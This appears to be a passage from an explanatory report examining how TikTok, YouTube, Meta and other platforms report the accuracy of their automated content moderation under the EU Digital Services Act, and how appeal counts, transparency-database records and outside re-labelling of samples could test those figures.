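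| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

To get the last column, let θ be the share of violations among the tested items, and let A, P and R be accuracy, precision and recall. The system misses θ(1 − R) of the items and correctly removes θR. For each correct removal it makes (1 − P)/P wrongful ones. The misses and the wrongful removals together are the share it got wrong, 1 − A, so

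θ = (1 − A)/((1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P).

For TikTok, the share of tested items that broke the rules works out to 0.082/(0.062 + 0.023), or about 96%. Far less than 96% of what people post on TikTok breaks its rules, so TikTok can't have measured these figures on a random sample of posts. A program that removed every item in such a test would have an accuracy of about 96%, higher than the 91.8% that TikTok reported.

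YouTube's accuracy figure for user content is just as uninformative. About 1% of the tested items were violations, so a program that removed nothing would also have scored 98.9%. The software caught almost none of the violations. This may be because YouTube counted only the videos that software removed without a person deciding, but Trujillo and colleagues couldn't establish the cause from the published data.

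Snapchat reported a precision of 94%, a recall of 95% and an accuracy of 84%. If all three had been calculated from the same items and in the same way, accuracy would have to be at least about 89%, so Snapchat probably used different items, or a different way of averaging, for each measure.

The recall a company reports depends heavily on how hard it looks for violations it has missed. The platform in the first section had a recall of 70% and missed 3,900 violations. If users reported 400 of those, and the platform counted only those 400 as misses, it would report a recall of 96%. Facebook's figure of 52% may be lower than X's 98.7% simply because Facebook measured recall more honestly.

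Trujillo and colleagues also found that few platforms followed the rule on languages. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while X covered seven. Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead of by language, so a figure for Belgium, for example, can't show whether a filter works worse in Dutch than in French.

### TikTok's recall and its automation share

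TikTok's recall figure of 93.8% has a different meaning in Social Media Today's summary of TikTok's report for the same six months. According to the summary, automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review. The summary and the table both give precision as 97.6%.

The match suggests that TikTok's "recall" is the share of detected violations that software handled alone. If so, it isn't really recall, and neither were YouTube's percentages for automated flagging. TikTok could then raise its figure just by having people remove fewer videos.

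The figures are also hard to compare over time. TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* (2025) gave an "accuracy rate of 99.2%" for the first half of 2025, before the template. If that measured the same thing as the later accuracy of 91.8%, TikTok's error rate rose about tenfold in six months, from 0.8% to 8.2%. If it was a precision figure, the share of removals that were wrong tripled, from 0.8% to 2.4%. A change of method is at least as likely as either of these increases.

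The number of removals also rose, from about 27.8 million in the first half of 2025 (TikTok, 2025) to about 112 million in the second half, according to Social Media Today. Social Media Today attributes the increase to more users and better detection, but TikTok's EU audience grew by only about 5%. Removals roughly quadrupled in the same period that the template took effect, so it is more likely that TikTok began counting them differently.

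Automation has since increased slightly. Software made 94.1% of TikTok's roughly 104 million removals in the first half of 2026 without human review, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. With fewer people making decisions, TikTok's error rate depends even more on its software's precision and recall, which outsiders can't check.

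### Two official records that disagree

Platforms also have to send the EU's Transparency Database a record of each restriction they impose. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the reports for actions that platforms took on their own initiative against content that broke their rules.

| Service | Actions in the database | Actions in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
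| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |

Other details conflict even where the totals roughly agree. Meta reported extensive automated moderation on Facebook and Instagram, but marked none of its database records as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its records as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X had usually acted on the day the content appeared.

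These mismatches make the database a poor starting point for an outside audit, which needs a complete list of decisions to sample from, though they don't show which record is right. YouTube's records in the database could be missing more than 99% of the actions against user content in its report, and a random sample of those records would miss them too. The records also don't link to the posts, so nobody could use them to re-label the posts.

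### What companies' own records can prove

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) shows that outsiders can work out a minimum number of wrongful removals from the count of successful appeals, without seeing any posts. All three work at Meta, and their argument is theoretical, with no test on real data.

Let W be the number of wrongful removals and S the number that the platform reversed on appeal. Each reversal is a removal that the platform itself has admitted was wrong, so W must be at least S. Some reversals may not be real admissions, for instance if the platform restored a post out of goodwill. If g is the share of such reversals, then

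W ≥ (1 − g)S.

Suppose a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. The 3% limit allows 30,000 mistakes, so the platform has broken its promise unless it made more than 36% of the reversals for some reason other than a mistaken removal.

This works even though people who appeal differ from those who don't, because mistakes that nobody appeals can only push the true total above the minimum. The minimum also holds before all the appeals have arrived. In the example, the platform would exceed its limit once about 64% of the 47,000 reversals had come in.

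The minimum error rate may be far below the true rate. In the previous section's first example, 100,000 of a million removals were wrong but only 5,000 were reversed. The minimum is therefore 0.5%, so a platform that had promised at most 3% would appear to be within its limit even though its true rate was 10%. A platform can also lower the minimum by refusing valid appeals.

To give a minimum error rate, the reversals counted must come from the same set of removals. YouTube's figures for spring 2020 suggest that at least 1.4% of its removals were wrong, but some of the videos it reinstated had been removed in the previous quarter. A strict minimum would require tracking each removed video until its owner could no longer appeal. Agarwal and colleagues consider such mismatches the most likely cause of a false alarm.

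User reports set a limit on recall in the same way. If a platform leaves C violations up and removes them only after users report them, it missed at least C. With D removals, recall can be at most

D/(D + C).

A platform with a million removals and 140,000 confirmed misses caught at most about 88% of violations, so it can't have met a target of 95%. This limit will be too low if the removal count leaves out any of the ways the platform removes violations. Otherwise the limit is generous, because it treats every removal as correct and ignores violations that nobody reported.

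### Testing the audit with reversals

Agarwal and colleagues also warn against concluding that a filter must be bad because the platform's reversals outnumber the mistakes estimated from an audit. Suppose a platform has reversed 47,000 of a million removals, and auditors find 20 mistakes in a sample of 1,000. The true error rate is then probably no higher than about 3%, or 30,000 of the million.

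The comparison shows that the audit and the appeal records contradict each other. A worse filter alone would not explain this, because a sound audit would have found more mistakes and its upper limit would have risen as well. If that limit is right 97.5% of the time and the records are sound, reversals can exceed it at most 2.5% of the time, no matter how many mistakes the filter makes.

Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a failed test of moderation quality, but it is useful to an outsider checking whether the audit was done well. A contradiction means that chance skewed the audit's result, its sample or labels were faulty, or the reversals were miscounted. Agreement proves much less, because auditors and appeal reviewers who misread a rule in the same way will miss the same mistakes.

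EU law doesn't require platforms to publish the information these checks need. A platform has to report how accurate its systems were, but it doesn't have to set a target in advance that outsiders could check the results against. The law would also let it define accuracy as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal. The platform that reversed 5,000 of a million removals could then report an accuracy of 99.5%, even though only 90% of its removals were correct. If it refused half of the valid appeals, its reported accuracy would rise to 99.75%.

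Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish a target in advance along with their counts of removals, reversals and confirmed misses. A company could protect itself by choosing an easy target, so they suggest requiring each company to publish the target it uses internally and explain any change to it.

### What outside auditors check

Outside experts have examined companies' figures, but mostly without judging posts. Barnett reviewed YouTube's sampling design without access to its data or code. In 2022 the accounting firm EY assessed Meta's enforcement report by checking Meta's controls and how it calculated its figures, which doesn't show that EY re-labelled any content.

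An accountant who checks only a company's records and arithmetic won't discover that the company's own auditors misjudged posts. Suppose the auditors approve 950 of 1,000 sampled removals, but outside experts would approve only 900. The accountant would correctly confirm that the company had measured a precision of 95%. Someone would have to look at the posts to discover that it should have been 90%.

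The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they have met their legal duties. KPMG (2026) compared the audit reports and found that results are steadily improving but that content moderation and transparency reporting "remain challenging".

A platform can improve its audit result by publishing on time and filling in the template properly, without reducing wrongful removals. Even a recall figure measured only on known violations might pass the audit, since the template has no rule against it. According to Davy, the first audit reports don't really address how to measure whether moderation works.

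The table compares how likely each kind of check is to reveal three faults in a company's audit.

| Outside check | Badly designed sample | Calculation error | Auditors who misread a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the method, like Barnett's | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Check of controls and calculation, like EY's | Possible | Likely | Unlikely |
| Yearly legal audit | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
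| Outsiders label their own random sample | Likely | Likely | Likely |

If outside reviewers' estimate differed from the company's, the reviewers would still have to find out why, because a large calculation error and a badly drawn sample could produce the same gap. Bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe judge individual posts, but only those that somebody disputes.

### What re-labelling a random sample would require

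To check a company's figures, outsiders would need a complete list of its decisions, including posts it left up. They would also have to control the random draw, because a company that chose the sample could leave out embarrassing cases. They could do this by supplying the random number that determines which items the company's software picks, after the company has finalized the list.

The company would have to keep a copy of each sampled post, with enough context to judge it, even if the user later deleted it. Missing posts quickly make a result useless. If outsiders sample 1,000 removals but receive only 900, and find that 45 of those were wrong, the error rate in the full sample could be anywhere from 4.5% to 14.5%. Platforms usually didn't send Appeals Centre Europe the disputed content, so access would probably have to be compulsory.

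Outside reviewers labelling a sample would need the platform's internal guidance from the day of each decision. Otherwise they might count a disagreement about the rules as a mistake by the filter. They shouldn't see what the platform decided, and somebody would have to measure their own error rates on a gold set, a group of items with trusted labels. Some material is private or illegal to share, so the reviewers might have to work on the company's premises.

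The EU's existing rules on data access offer only part of this. Davy notes that Article 40 of the Digital Services Act now lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms, but it is too early to know what they will learn. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the Commission provisionally found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data. Researchers can use public data to look for missed violations, but they can't use it to measure precision because it doesn't include removed posts.

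Checking precision would not take many labels. If about 95% of removals are correct, around 200 labels give a margin of error of three percentage points. Covering all 24 official EU languages would take about 4,900 labels, or some 160 hours of work at two minutes each. Measuring recall would require far more labels. If 0.1% of views in each language were of violating content, estimating that share to within 20% of its true value would take about 96,000 randomly drawn views per language, or 2.3 million in total. Outsiders could reduce this number without biasing the estimate by using the company's risk scores for weighted sampling.

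A cheaper option is for outsiders to re-label part of the company's own audit sample. If they re-labelled 1,000 of the audited removals and disagreed with 3% of the labels, the margin of error on that 3% would be about 1.1 percentage points. They would also need to check how the company drew the sample, because re-labelling tests only the labels.
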